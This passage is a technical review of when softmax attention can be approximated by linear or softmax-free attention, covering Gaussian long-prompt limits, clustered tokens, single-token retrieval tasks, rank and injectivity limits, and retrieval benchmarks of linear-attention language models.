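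The kernel width also matters. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a softmax model on three-dimensional inputs and extracted a setting from it that corresponds to $\sigma^2 \approx 0.09$. At this width, an example 30 degrees from the query gets 23% of the weight of an example identical to the query, and one 60 degrees away gets 0.4%. A softmax-free layer uses raw scores, which would give them 87% and 50%, so many moderately close examples of the wrong class can outweigh an example identical to the query.

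To find out how much each of these two features contributes, Dragutinović and colleagues compared four models on two-dimensional inputs.

| Model | Adjustable kernel width | Step size depends on context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-free attention | No | No | Clearly worse than softmax |
| Softmax attention with $\sigma^2 = 1$ | No | Yes | The adaptive step helps little |
| Kernel gradient step | Yes | No | Accuracy close to softmax, but higher loss |
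| Softmax attention | Yes | Yes | Best overall |

The right kernel width accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, and the adaptive step mainly improves the model's confidence. The width in the second row, $\sigma^2 = 1$, is far too broad for this task, since it gives an example 60 degrees away 61% of the maximum weight. That row therefore doesn't show that the adaptive step is useless without an adjustable width. A fixed but well-chosen width would be a fairer test of the adaptive step, and comparing the last two rows comes close to that.

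A further experiment supports this explanation. Dragutinović and colleagues selected 3,996 prompts with uneven distributions of examples and placed the query in either the most crowded or the sparsest region. The best step size for the kernel method differed between the two cases, so no constant step size could be best for both. The adaptive formula moved the step size toward the best value in each case.

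Trained softmax layers mostly matched the kernel formula. The match was less exact in ten dimensions, where the scale of the value matrix was still growing at the end of training. Some models also learned the reverse strategy, especially when there were few classes. They put the most weight on the examples furthest from the query and subtracted those examples' labels from the prediction. Softmax weights are always positive, but a negative value matrix makes the subtraction possible.

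For a single layer, the gradient step in kernel space is the same calculation as kernel smoothing, an older statistical method that predicts a weighted average of the labels of nearby examples, so experiments on one layer cannot distinguish between the two descriptions. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that gradient descent is the better description because it also explains how further layers reduce the remaining error. Dragutinović and colleagues leave deeper softmax models to future work, so their results do not test that argument for classification.

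## Long prompts: when softmax acts as a linear map

Softmax attention can behave linearly when scores are small. It can also do so when the prompt is long, even if scores are large. If the prompt is a random sample of tokens, sums over tokens become averages over a distribution as the prompt grows. If that distribution is Gaussian, the softmax output becomes a constant plus a linear function of the query. This is the strongest general justification for studying attention without softmax, but it depends on the distribution's shape and the prompt's length.

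### The limit for Gaussian tokens

Let the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be independent draws from one distribution, let $z$ be the query, and write $a = Uz$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax attention by $n$ turns both into averages, which approach their expected values as $n$ grows:

$$V\,\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{a^\top x_j}\,x_j}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{a^\top x_j}} \;\longrightarrow\; V\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{a^\top x}\,x]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{a^\top x}]}.$$

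For Gaussian tokens with mean $m$ and covariance $\Gamma$, the denominator is

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{a^\top x}] = e^{a^\top m + \frac{1}{2}a^\top \Gamma a}.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ gives the numerator, which is $(m + \Gamma a)$ times the same exponential. The exponentials cancel, and the output tends to

$$V(m + \Gamma U z).$$

The derivation does not assume that the scores are small. It relies on a special property of Gaussians. Multiplying the density by $e^{a^\top x}$ and rescaling it gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and a mean shifted by $\Gamma a$. A stronger query therefore shifts the attention-weighted distribution of tokens further without making it narrower.

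The limit has the same form as linearised softmax, but with the distribution's mean $m$ and covariance $\Gamma$ instead of the prompt's. The softmax-free output tends to $V(\Gamma + mm^\top)Uz$. Boursier and Boyer point out that the two limits are equal for centred Gaussian tokens. If the mean is not zero, the difference remains however long the prompt is.

*Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) uses the same shift of the mean to extend a result from softmax-free heads to softmax heads. The two kinds of head make the same predictions in the limit if the values have no constant offset, and a free constant at the model's output can absorb any offset the values do have.

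### How long is long enough

A one-dimensional case shows why large scores require long prompts. Suppose the tokens are standard Gaussian numbers and $V = 1$, so the scores have standard deviation $a$ and the output should approach $a$ as the prompt grows. For $a = 3$ and 100 tokens, the largest token is typically about 2.5. The softmax output is a weighted average of the tokens, so it cannot exceed the largest one and cannot get close to 3.

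For long prompts, the usual approximation for a ratio of averages gives a mean squared error of $e^{a^2}(1+a^2)/n$ for softmax. For raw scores, the mean squared error is $2a^2/n$. The table shows how many tokens each form needs for a typical error of 0.1.

| Standard deviation of the scores | Tokens needed with softmax | Tokens needed with raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 50 |
| 1 | 540 | 200 |
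| 2 | 27,000 | 800 |
| 3 | 8.1 million | 1,800 |

The softmax column grows so fast because the tokens that determine the output lie about $a$ standard deviations above the mean, and very few tokens are that far above it.

A trained layer receives many different queries, and long ones produce large scores. Boursier and Boyer therefore average the squared gap between the finite and the infinite prompt over random queries. They prove that this average is at most

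$$c_1\,\sigma^6\,\frac{\ln n}{n^{c_2/\sigma^2}}.$$

This bound requires the tokens to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma \ge 1$. The constants depend on the number of entries per token and on the weights. For short queries, the proof shows that the numerator and denominator are close to their expected values. This can fail for long queries, but such queries are rare, and the convex hull limits the error when they occur.

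A more explicit version of the bound has one term proportional to $\ln n / n^{1/3}$ and another proportional to $\ln n / n^{1/(192\sigma^2\|U\|^2)}$, where $\|U\|$ is the largest factor by which $U$ can lengthen a vector. With a larger score matrix, more queries count as long, so the second exponent shrinks. Even for $\sigma = \|U\| = 1$, the second term rises until $n$ reaches about $10^{83}$, then falls. The bound proves that the gap eventually closes, but an analyst cannot use it to judge whether a prompt of 1,000 or 100,000 tokens is long enough.

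In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) obtain sharper rates for a different quantity, the average of the outputs over all tokens in the prompt. Their rate depends on what they call the attention horizon, $H = \|\Gamma^{1/2} U \Gamma^{1/2}\|$, which is large when the score matrix emphasises directions in which the tokens vary a lot. For Gaussian tokens, they predict that the error falls as $n^{-1/(2(1+H^2))}$. Halving the error takes four times as many tokens if $H$ is close to zero, 16 times as many if $H = 1$, and about a million times as many if $H = 3$. Simulations agreed with this prediction over a wide range of horizons, but there is still no proof that the rate cannot be improved. For one-dimensional Gaussian tokens and infinitely large scores, the error falls only as $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, so going from a thousand tokens to a million would reduce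 it by 29%.

These results assume the weights stay fixed as the prompt grows. If the scores grow too, the limit can be very different. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) multiplies the scores by a factor that rises with prompt length $n$. If the factor rises slowly, softmax still averages over a growing number of tokens close to the query. If it rises faster than a certain power of $n$, attention collapses onto the single nearest token.

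### From outputs to training

Proving a theorem about training requires the gradients to converge as well as the outputs. Boursier and Boyer prove a similar bound for the gradients with respect to $U$ and $V$, with an extra factor of $\ln n$ for $U$. For general in-context learning tasks, they then compare two training runs that start from the same weights, one with prompts of length $n$ and one with infinitely long prompts.

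Small differences between the gradients can build up during training, so the proof compares the two runs only up to a fixed time $T$, when the infinite-prompt run is almost finished. If the prompt is long enough, the runs stay close until $T$. After that, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps cannot raise the loss, so the final loss of the finite-prompt run is at most slightly above that of the infinite-prompt run. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, light-tailed tokens and weights that stay bounded in the infinite-prompt run.

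This guarantee is stronger for the loss than for the weights. The weights of the two runs are close at time $T$, but the finite-prompt weights may drift afterwards and may not converge at all. A conclusion about how well a softmax-free layer can learn a task therefore transfers more safely than one about the exact weights it learns. The theorem also does not specify how long the prompts must be.

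Linear regression from examples in the prompt fits the theory well. For a fixed $w$, each token $(x_j, w \cdot x_j)$ is Gaussian with mean zero if the inputs are, because the label is a linear function of the input. With an infinite prompt, the softmax layer is then the same as the softmax-free layer, whose training Zhang, Frei and Bartlett had already analysed. Boursier and Boyer conclude that a softmax layer trained on long enough prompts gets arbitrarily close to the best possible loss, which is zero if the labels contain no noise. This requires initial weights that are small and keep inputs and labels in separate blocks. The proof allows the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. Chen, Sheen and colleagues had obtained explicit rates for softmax in 2024, but only for inputs with equal variance in every direction.

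For five independent inputs with variance one, the input block of the limiting score matrix is 0.67 times the identity, and the value matrix multiplies labels by 1.50. A typical query's scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.5. The Gaussian limit still applies at that spread, but the small-score expansion would not have been enough, because the linearised weights are often negative.

To test their theory, Boursier and Boyer trained softmax and softmax-free layers on this task with noisy labels, using the same initial weights and data for both. With longer prompts, the two layers' outputs and gradients were closer at the start, and their weights stayed closer during training. The softmax-free layer consistently had the lower loss, although the gap narrowed as prompts grew. This may be because a softmax average is noisier than a raw-score average at the same prompt length, as the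 table above shows.

Correlated inputs slowed the approach to the best loss and made the distance between the two runs more erratic, especially for short prompts. Training was also less reliable without softmax, and some runs failed and had to be restarted with a new random seed. This difference in reliability disappears in the infinite-prompt limit.

### How far text departs from the assumptions

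The theory covers a single attention layer whose input tokens are independent. Words in a text depend on their neighbours, so a thousand of them may contain less information than a thousand independent draws. With a causal mask, early tokens have short prompts however long the text is. The theory also assumes that the query is drawn separately from the tokens it attends to, but Boursier and Boyer argue that including it in the prompt would not change the rate.

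The limit can still hold when attention layers are stacked, because a linear map turns Gaussian tokens into Gaussian tokens. A feedforward layer between them generally breaks it. The training theorem covers only a single layer.

There is some evidence that activations in language models are roughly Gaussian. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, found that the entries of the hidden states (the models' token vectors) and queries in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B had single-peaked, approximately Gaussian distributions, apart from a few extreme outliers. This is weaker than what the limit requires. Token vectors can form clusters even if a histogram of their entries has one peak, and the exponential gives outliers much more influence than an ordinary average does.

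Bohbot and colleagues measured convergence on real text, using the language model BigBird and pools of about 500,000 tokens from Wikipedia and news articles. They compared attention over samples of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens with attention over the whole pool. The error fell more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and most slowly in layers with a large horizon. Sampling partly from a window around each query, which is closer to how text is arranged, did not remove the slowdown. These experiments test only convergence to attention over the whole pool, which may itself be far from linear.

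The weights in trained models suggest that it often is. *MomentKV* (Li, Li and Lan, 2026) studied language models that save memory by discarding most of their stored keys and values. In LLaMA-3-8B, 128 selected tokens out of 4,096 held more than 92% of the attention weight on average. If the scores were Gaussian, they would need a standard deviation of about 3.3 or more for 3% of the tokens to hold that much. By the formula above, softmax would then need about 50 million tokens to get within 0.1 of its limit. Attention sinks probably explain part of the concentration, but they do not fit a Gaussian sample either.

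The linear form works better for the tokens with little weight. Li and colleagues keep exact softmax for the 128 selected tokens and summarise the rest by their number, mean key, mean value and the covariance between their values and keys. They approximate the output of the remaining tokens as the mean value plus the covariance times the query, as linearised softmax does, so the approximation is accurate only if those tokens' scores are close together.

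The table shows the average scores of LLaMA-3.1-8B on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents.

| What the model uses | Average score |
|---|---|
| 128 tokens only | 43.21 |
| 128 tokens and the mean value of the rest | 44.15 |
| 128 tokens, the mean value and the covariance term | 46.38 |
| All tokens with exact softmax | 49.29 |

The full summary recovers about half of the lost performance. A small part of the gain comes from choosing which tokens to discard so that the summary fits them well. That choice alone raised the score by 0.57. In this model, then, a linear map usefully describes attention to low-weight tokens, but not attention as a whole.

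### Clusters bring selection back

Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, replace the single Gaussian with several clusters. Each token belongs to cluster $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and is then a Gaussian draw with mean $m_k$ and covariance $\Gamma$. The prompt is again infinitely long, so the output is still a ratio of expected values. The denominator is now a sum over clusters,

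$$\sum_k \pi_k\, e^{a^\top m_k + \frac{1}{2}a^\top\Gamma a},$$

and the numerator has an extra factor of $m_k + \Gamma a$ in each term. The factor $e^{\frac{1}{2}a^\top\Gamma a}$ is common to all terms and cancels, which leaves

$$V\Gamma U z + V\sum_k \alpha_k(z)\, m_k, \qquad \alpha_k(z) = \frac{\pi_k\, e^{m_k^\top U z}}{\sum_l \pi_l\, e^{m_l^\top U z}}.$$

The first term is the linear map for a single centred Gaussian. The second is a weighted average of the cluster centres. In the limit, its weights are a softmax over clusters instead of individual tokens, and clusters with more tokens get more weight, all else equal. If the clusters have different covariances $\Gamma_k$, the exponent also contains $\frac{1}{2}(Uz)^\top\Gamma_k Uz$. Widely spread clusters then gain weight as the query's norm grows, because they contain more tokens with extreme scores.

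The softmax-free limit for the same tokens is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\, V(\Gamma + m_k m_k^\top)\, U z.$$

Here the clusters are always weighted by the fixed proportions $\pi_k$. A query that matches one centre well increases that cluster's contribution without reducing the others'.

Suppose the tokens are single numbers in two equally large clusters, centred at 3 and −3 with variance 1, and $U = V = 1$. Softmax weights the two clusters in proportion to $e^{3z}$ and $e^{-3z}$, so the weighted average of the centres is $3\tanh(3z)$. The output with softmax is $z + 3\tanh(3z)$, compared with $(1 + 9)z = 10z$ for the softmax-free form.

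| Query $z$ | Softmax weight of the cluster at 3 | Softmax output | Softmax-free output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 86% | 2.45 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 3.99 | 10 |
| 3 | 100% | 6.00 | 30 |

Near zero, both forms have a slope of 10, because a small change in the query shifts weight from one cluster to the other. Once softmax puts nearly all its weight on one cluster, only the linear term can still grow, so the slope falls to 1, while the softmax-free form keeps its slope of 10.

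A single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10 has the same mean and variance as the two clusters, but its softmax limit is $10z$ at every $z$. So to decide whether a softmax-free analysis transfers, one has to check not only the mean and covariance of the tokens but also whether they form clusters whose centres get clearly different scores.

Part of the gap in the table is a difference in scale, which training could correct. For queries from the same two clusters, the line $1.9z$ fits the softmax output with a mean squared error of only 2.4% of the output's mean square. The remaining difference matters for some tasks but not others, and Gabet and colleagues analyse one of each.

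### Classification and denoising

In the classification task, each class is a Gaussian cluster and both have the same covariance. The tokens contain an input and its label, 1 or −1, and the layer has to classify a new input $x$. The cluster identity reduces the prediction to

$$w^\top x + b + \frac{r}{1 + e^{-(s_0 + s^\top x)}},$$

where $w$, $b$, $r$ and $s$ depend on the attention weights and $s_0$ on the sizes of the classes. The best possible classifier for such data is a linear function plus a constant, so the last term, which contains the choice between clusters, is redundant. Training can remove it by making $r$ zero, or make it constant by making $s$ zero.

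The redundant term still affects training. Gabet and colleagues prove that, unless the two class means are exact opposites, every point where the gradient vanishes is either optimal or a saddle point from which some direction lowers the loss. This does not guarantee that training converges, because the loss can approach its minimum while the weights grow without limit. They prove convergence from initial weights close to a solution with $r = 0$ and $s \neq 0$, and from a special set of initial weights when the classes are equally large and have opposite means. In a simulation, training was markedly slower near the solutions with $s = 0$.

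A softmax-free head could not fully replace softmax even here, because its output is linear in $x$ with no constant term. Unless the best $b$ is zero, $b$ would have to come from elsewhere.

In the denoising task, the layer receives a noisy vector and has to estimate the original, using a prompt of other noisy vectors from the same clusters. Suppose there are two clusters with variance $\gamma^2$ in every direction and centres of equal length, and the noise has variance $\xi^2$. Let $\rho = \gamma^2/(\gamma^2+\xi^2)$ be the share of the variance within a cluster that does not come from noise. The best estimate is

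$$\rho\, z + (1-\rho)\sum_k \beta_k(z)\, m_k,$$

where $\beta_k(z)$ is the probability that $z$ came from cluster $k$. This has the same structure as the softmax output, and choosing $U = I/(\gamma^2+\xi^2)$ makes the attention weights $\alpha_k$ equal to $\beta_k$. However, a single head with this $U$ multiplies both terms by the same value matrix, although they need different factors. Gabet and colleagues prove that no other choice of $U$ avoids the problem, so one head is enough only if $\gamma^2 = \xi^2$. Two heads are always enough for vectors with at least two entries.

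Softmax-free attention cannot reach the lowest possible error, however many heads or layers it has. For a given distribution of prompt tokens, its output is a linear function of the query, but the best estimate is nonlinear. In one dimension, with centres at 3 and −3, $\gamma^2 = 1$ and $\xi^2 = 4$, the best linear estimate has a mean squared error of 2.86, almost a quarter higher than the minimum of 2.31. Longer prompts or more training do not shrink this gap.

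With residual connections, a softmax layer can use the same weights for any two cluster centres of equal length and any proportions between the clusters, as long as the two variances stay the same. The attention head gets the centres and proportions from the prompt, and a scaled copy of the query corrects the linear term. In the simpler case of fixed clusters, Gabet and colleagues also trained a two-head layer on two-dimensional data and brought its error close to the minimum, but they have not proved that training always works.

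They also studied repeatedly applying the best denoiser to its own output, for two equally likely clusters that each consist of a single point. If half the distance between the points is at most the standard deviation of the noise, every starting vector ends up at the midpoint. If the points are further apart, almost every starting vector moves to one of two separate positions, which are close to the original points when the separation is large. A linear map cannot sort vectors this way, because repeating it can only shrink, preserve or enlarge the differences along each direction.

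## Picking out one token from many

Gabet and colleagues proved that softmax-free attention does not reach the lowest possible error when denoising tokens that form clusters. Retrieval is even harder, because only one token holds the answer and the rest are noise.

Suppose the relevant token has a score of 5 and 999 irrelevant tokens have random scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tokens' values are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. With raw scores as weights, and ignoring the common divisor, the relevant token contributes 5 times its value. The irrelevant tokens, about half of which have negative weights, together add noise with a standard deviation of about 32. Doubling every score doesn't help, because it doubles both the signal and the noise. Softmax initially gives the relevant token only about 8% of the weight, but doubling every score raises that share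 to about 75%.

### A task with one relevant token

Duranthon and colleagues studied this problem in a task they call single-location regression. Each input is a sequence of $L$ token vectors, and the label depends on only one of them, at a random position that the model does not know. The model has to learn two hidden directions from labelled sequences. A token's projection on the key direction, $\chi_j$, is evidence about whether that token is the relevant one. Its projection on the value direction, $y_j$, is the label the sequence would have if that token were relevant.

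In the spiked variant, $\chi_j$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean is $\sqrt{\nu}$ for the relevant token and 0 for the others, where $\nu$ is the signal strength. In the max variant, all tokens come from the same distribution, and token $j$ is the relevant one with probability proportional to $e^{\nu\chi_j}$. For very large $\nu$, the relevant token is always the one with the largest $\chi_j$.

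The best possible prediction is the average of the $y_j$, weighted by the probability that each token is the relevant one. In the spiked variant, by Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to $e^{\sqrt{\nu}\chi_j}$, which is the ratio of the two Gaussian densities up to a constant. In the max variant, it is proportional to $e^{\nu\chi_j}$ by definition. Dividing by the sum over all tokens gives the softmax weights, with scores $\sqrt{\nu}\chi_j$ in the spiked variant and $\nu\chi_j$ in the max variant. A single softmax layer with the right directions and scale therefore reaches the lowest possible error.

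This result depends partly on the design of the task. If the relevant token differed from the others in variance instead of in mean, the log density ratio would contain a $\chi_j^2$ term. The layer's scores are linear in the tokens because its query is fixed, so they could not represent that term, and softmax would no longer be optimal.

For other weights $w_j$, the error follows from a short calculation. The $y_j$ are independent with variance 1, so each token adds noise in proportion to its squared weight. If the layer has learned both directions and the best scale for the values, the mean squared error is

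$$1 - \frac{(\mathbb{E}[w_*])^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_j w_j^2\big]},$$

where $w_*$ is the weight of the relevant token. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

Duranthon and colleagues compare softmax with one plus the score, $w_j = 1 + a\chi_j$. In the spiked variant, the best $a$ gives an error of

$$1 - \frac{L + \nu(L-1)}{L^2 + \nu(L-1)}.$$

For $L = 10$ and $\nu = 100$, this is 0.09. The relevant token has an average weight of 91, while the other weights scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 9. The softmax error is below $10^{-10}$ for these values and falls exponentially as $\nu$ grows. For strong signals, the error of the linear weights is close to $L/\nu$, so doubling the sequence length requires doubling the signal strength to keep the same error. The paper states this approximation as $L/((L-1)\nu)$, which does not follow from its exact formula and would give 0.011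 here.

Long sequences do even more damage in the max variant. If the relevant token is always the one with the largest $\chi_j$, the linear error is

$$1 - \frac{1 + f(L)^2}{L},$$

where $f(L)$ is the expected maximum of $L$ standard Gaussian numbers. This maximum grows very slowly, from 1.5 for ten tokens to 3.2 for a thousand. The error therefore rises from 0.66 for ten tokens to 0.93 for a hundred and 0.99 for a thousand, which is hardly better than ignoring the input. Softmax can bring the error as close to zero as desired at any length by making the scores large enough.

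Linear attention also does worse when sequence lengths vary. In the max variant, its error is 0.39 if lengths 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, compared with 0.34 if every sequence has two tokens. Duranthon and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of linear attention, but dividing the weights by the number of tokens would again remove the increase and give an error of 0.33 for mixed lengths.

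All these formulas assume that the learned key and value directions do not mix. For sequences of ten tokens, Duranthon and colleagues found other minima of the error where the layer mixes the two directions. Those minima had higher error in every case, but there is no proof that training avoids them.

### What the exponential and the row total each contribute

On this task, the S-shaped function erf and row-normalised softplus had errors between those of softmax and the linear weights. Erf did worse when sequence lengths varied, and softplus did worse on long sequences.

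The error formula helps explain this pattern. In some layers, such as those using erf or the unnormalised exponential, each weight depends only on that token's own score. In the max variant, the best such weight is the probability that a given score is the largest, $\Phi(\chi_j)^{L-1}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This weight gives an error of $(L-1)/(2L-1)$, and no function can do better without a row total or some other comparison between tokens. The table compares this limit with the other forms.

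| Weights | Error with 2 tokens | Error with 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One plus the score | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Best function of each token's own score | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Softplus with row normalisation, very large scores | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Softmax, very large scores | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the row total accounts for nearly all of the improvement with two tokens, but with 1,000 tokens it barely helps unless the function also grows steeply. About half of the scores are positive, and softplus is nearly linear for large scores, so the largest score gets only about 0.8% of the weight.

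A steep function without a row total works like a fixed threshold. It removes most of the irrelevant tokens, but the largest score varies between inputs, so sometimes several tokens pass and sometimes none do. Dividing by the row total solves this by making each token's weight depend on how its score compares with the others in the same input. Selecting one token from a long input therefore requires both parts of softmax, the steep function and the row total.

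### Training with limited data

These are the errors with unlimited training data. To study limited data, Duranthon and colleagues let the number of training sequences $N$ and the number of entries per token $D$ both grow while keeping $N/D$ fixed. They calculated the resulting test error with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. The predicted errors closely matched those of layers they trained on sequences of three tokens.

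Softmax had a lower test error than the linear weights in every setting compared. It was no longer optimal, because it had to estimate the hidden directions from limited data, but its error approached the best possible error as $N/D$ grew.

Practical algorithms may not achieve the best possible error. With noiseless labels, about $D$ sequences are in principle enough to recover the value direction, but the best known efficient algorithms need more. This gap grows with sequence length and shrinks with signal strength. In a few cases with weak regularisation, softmax training from random weights also failed to reach the global minimum, although training that started from the true directions found it.

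### Different tokens for different queries

Single-location regression uses one fixed query, whereas in text each position may need a different token. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) studies a task in which the query determines what to retrieve. Small softmax transformers reached 100% accuracy in every run at every task size. Models whose heads averaged all earlier tokens equally got worse quickly as the task grew. This shows that weights that depend on content help, but the experiment did not include raw scores, which also depend on content.

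Using raw scores as weights also limits the rank of the weight matrix. The $n \times n$ matrix of scores is the product of an $n \times d_k$ matrix of queries and a $d_k \times n$ matrix of keys, so its rank is at most $d_k$, the head dimension. If each of $n$ queries has to select a different token, the ideal weight matrix has a single 1 in every row and column, with zeros elsewhere, and therefore has rank $n$. With 4,096 tokens and a head dimension of 64, even the best rank-64 approximation has a total squared error equal to 98% of the sum of the target's squared entries. Adding one to the scores or centring them raises the rank limit by at most one, and dividing each row by a nonzero total does not change it.

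Softmax avoids this limit because it exponentiates each score separately. For example, if eight tokens are spaced evenly on a circle of radius one, and each token's key and query both equal its position, the matrix of dot products has rank 2, and each token gives each of its two neighbours 71% as much raw weight as it gives itself. Multiplying the dot products by 20 and then applying softmax puts 99.4% of each query's weight on the matching token and produces a weight matrix of full rank. Two entries per key are enough here, but more tokens on the same circle would need larger scores to be picked out as sharply.

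*MHLA* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the ranks of attention matrices in DeiT-T, a small image classifier. For several kinds of efficient linear attention, the rank never exceeded the head dimension, and the weights were spread more evenly than with softmax. The paper also argues that the weights approach uniformity as inputs get longer, because all queries share one summary of the keys and values. The rank limit alone does not imply this, because it restricts how much the weights can differ between queries but not how concentrated each query's weights are. For example, a rank-one matrix can put all of every query's weight on the same token.

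*MHLA* remedies this by dividing the input into blocks, summarising each block separately and letting every block of queries use its own learned mixture of the summaries. This raises the limit on the rank from the head dimension to the sum of the limits for the individual blocks.

### When different queries get the same weights

Han and colleagues identify another difference between softmax and linear attention: whether two different queries can receive identical weights over a fixed set of keys. If they can, the model cannot use the attention output to distinguish those queries. A function that never gives two different inputs the same result is called injective.

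Under a mild condition, softmax attention is injective, meaning that different queries get different weights. If queries $p$ and $q$ have the same softmax weights, their scores can differ only by a constant $c$, so $k_j^\top(p - q) = c$ for every key. If the keys do not all lie on one affine hyperplane, this is possible only for $p = q$. This condition usually holds because inputs tend to have many more tokens than each key has dimensions.

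Efficient linear attention applies a function $\phi$ to queries and keys, then divides each row of scores by its total. Multiplying $\phi(q)$ by any nonzero number therefore leaves the weights unchanged. Han and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ is continuous and its output has as many entries as its input, some pair of different queries always gets the same weights. If $\phi$ returns its input unchanged, even the opposite queries $q$ and $-q$ get the same weights. For example, if $q$ gives scores of 2, 0 and −1, their total is 1, so the weights are also 2, 0 and −1. The scores for $-q$ are −2, 0 and 1, and dividing them by their total of −1 gives the same weights.

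This argument does not apply to the softmax-free form that theorists use, which divides by the number of tokens. In that form, different queries get different weights whenever the keys span the space. The weakness Han and colleagues describe comes from dividing raw or similar scores by their row total.

They restore injectivity by subtracting the mean score instead of dividing by the total, then adding $1/n$ so that the weights sum to one. If $\phi$ is the identity, the result is linearised softmax with differently scaled scores. They tested the change in Swin-T, an image classifier.

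| Function $\phi$ | Accuracy with row total | Accuracy after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| ReLU after a linear map | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Leaky ReLU (small negative outputs allowed) | 1.5% | 79.8% |
| None | 0.2% | 80.2% |

Han and colleagues attribute the two failures to extreme confusion between queries. Dividing by totals close to zero is at least as plausible a cause, since both failures occur where scores can be negative. The gains in the first two rows are better evidence for injectivity, because ReLU prevents negative scores there.

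The original Swin-T with softmax reached 81.3%, so linearised weights come within about one point of softmax on this task. Adding a small learned contribution from each token's nine-token neighbourhood raised the subtractive version's accuracy to 82.4%. Image classification evidently needs little of the sharp selection that softmax is good at, or can get enough of it from nearby tokens.

### Retrieval in language models

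Language models show the same contrast between retrieval and other tasks, but their linear layers add features to the plain bilinear form, such as decay (which fades older tokens), learned gates and extra normalisation. Their results therefore do not directly measure the softmax-free layer in the theory.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, trained three such designs and a softmax model, LLaMA, at six sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To test retrieval, they hid a question and its answer in a long text and then asked the models the question. The table gives the results for the largest models.

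| Model | Retrieval score | Common-sense reasoning | Perplexity on WikiText-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (softmax) | 59.7 | 56.7 | 15.2 |
| TNL (fixed decay) | 20.5 | 58.6 | 14.1 |
| HGRN2 (decay depends on input) | 30.8 | 58.8 | 13.8 |
| cosFormer2 (no decay) | 23.6 | 57.9 | 13.5 |

The linear models were slightly better at predicting text and answering common-sense questions, but retrieved at most about half as well. Duranthon and colleagues cite these results to show that softmax is systematically better at retrieval, which is accurate for models with at least 410 million parameters. At the two smallest sizes, no model scored above 8 on retrieval, and TNL was slightly ahead of LLaMA.

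Newer designs still trail softmax, but their weakness is more specific. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) compared softmax with four recent designs in models of about 340 million parameters. These designs use gates, the delta rule or both. The delta rule corrects what the layer has already stored for a key instead of just adding to it. The difference was largest when a rare word occurred again at least 512 tokens after its first mention and followed the same token as before. In those cases, softmax gave the correct word roughly twice as much probability on average as the newer designs did. The difference was much smaller when the preceding token was new and so gave no exact cue.

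The wording of a question had a similar effect. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced answers in documents from the TriviaQA dataset so that the models could not rely on facts from training. Given the original questions, the softmax model produced the new answer 16.4% of the time and the best linear design, Kimi Delta Attention, 14.4%. When the prompt ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the rates rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. A test without an exact cue can therefore miss most of the difference between the two designs.

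Linear layers compress the past into a state of fixed size, which limits how much they can store. Suppose the state has $S$ entries and holds $n$ pairs of random keys and values. When a query looks up one key, the output's match with the right value is 1, while interference from the other pairs gives its match with any wrong value a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n/S}$. With $M$ possible values, the strongest wrong match is about $\sqrt{2\ln M \cdot n/S}$. The right value therefore usually wins as long as $n$ is below $S/(2\ln M)$, which is about $S/17$ for 4,096 values. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured a limit of about half that, $S/32$, across a wide range of head layouts and parameter counts.

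A single layer whose state is as large as that of one layer in their language models can therefore store thousands of pairs. They trained such layers on inputs with 4,096 pairs, and a linear layer without gates or the delta rule retrieved 3,018 of them. This is compatible with the poor results on single-location regression, because any interference adds to the error in regression, while choosing from a fixed list of answers only requires the output to match the right answer better than the others.

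Linear models do not reliably learn to use this capacity in ordinary training. When Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their pretrained models a 2,048-token passage to copy, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly, and DeltaNet, which is based on the delta rule alone, predicted 56%. DeltaNet could predict about half of the tokens without first being given the passage. After fine-tuning on copying, DeltaNet copied 99.8% of tokens correctly, even in 4,096-token passages.

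It also helped to make a gentler change during the last fifth of training, repeating some sentences within the context and giving more weight to predictions that benefited from distant text. All four linear designs then matched a normally trained softmax model on distant rare word pairs, though they became slightly worse at general language modelling. Such training improves softmax models too, so this result does not prove that the two kinds of attention are equally good at recall.

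Many developers avoid the problem by combining both kinds of layer. IBM's Granite-4.0-H 1B, for example, has only one softmax layer for every nine recurrent ones, according to *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026). *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that long-range recall in such models depends disproportionately on a few softmax layers, and that recurrent mechanisms can replace most of the others with little loss. The linear layers still contribute to retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* identified some that build the query for the softmax layers and early ones that re-encode each token's identity.

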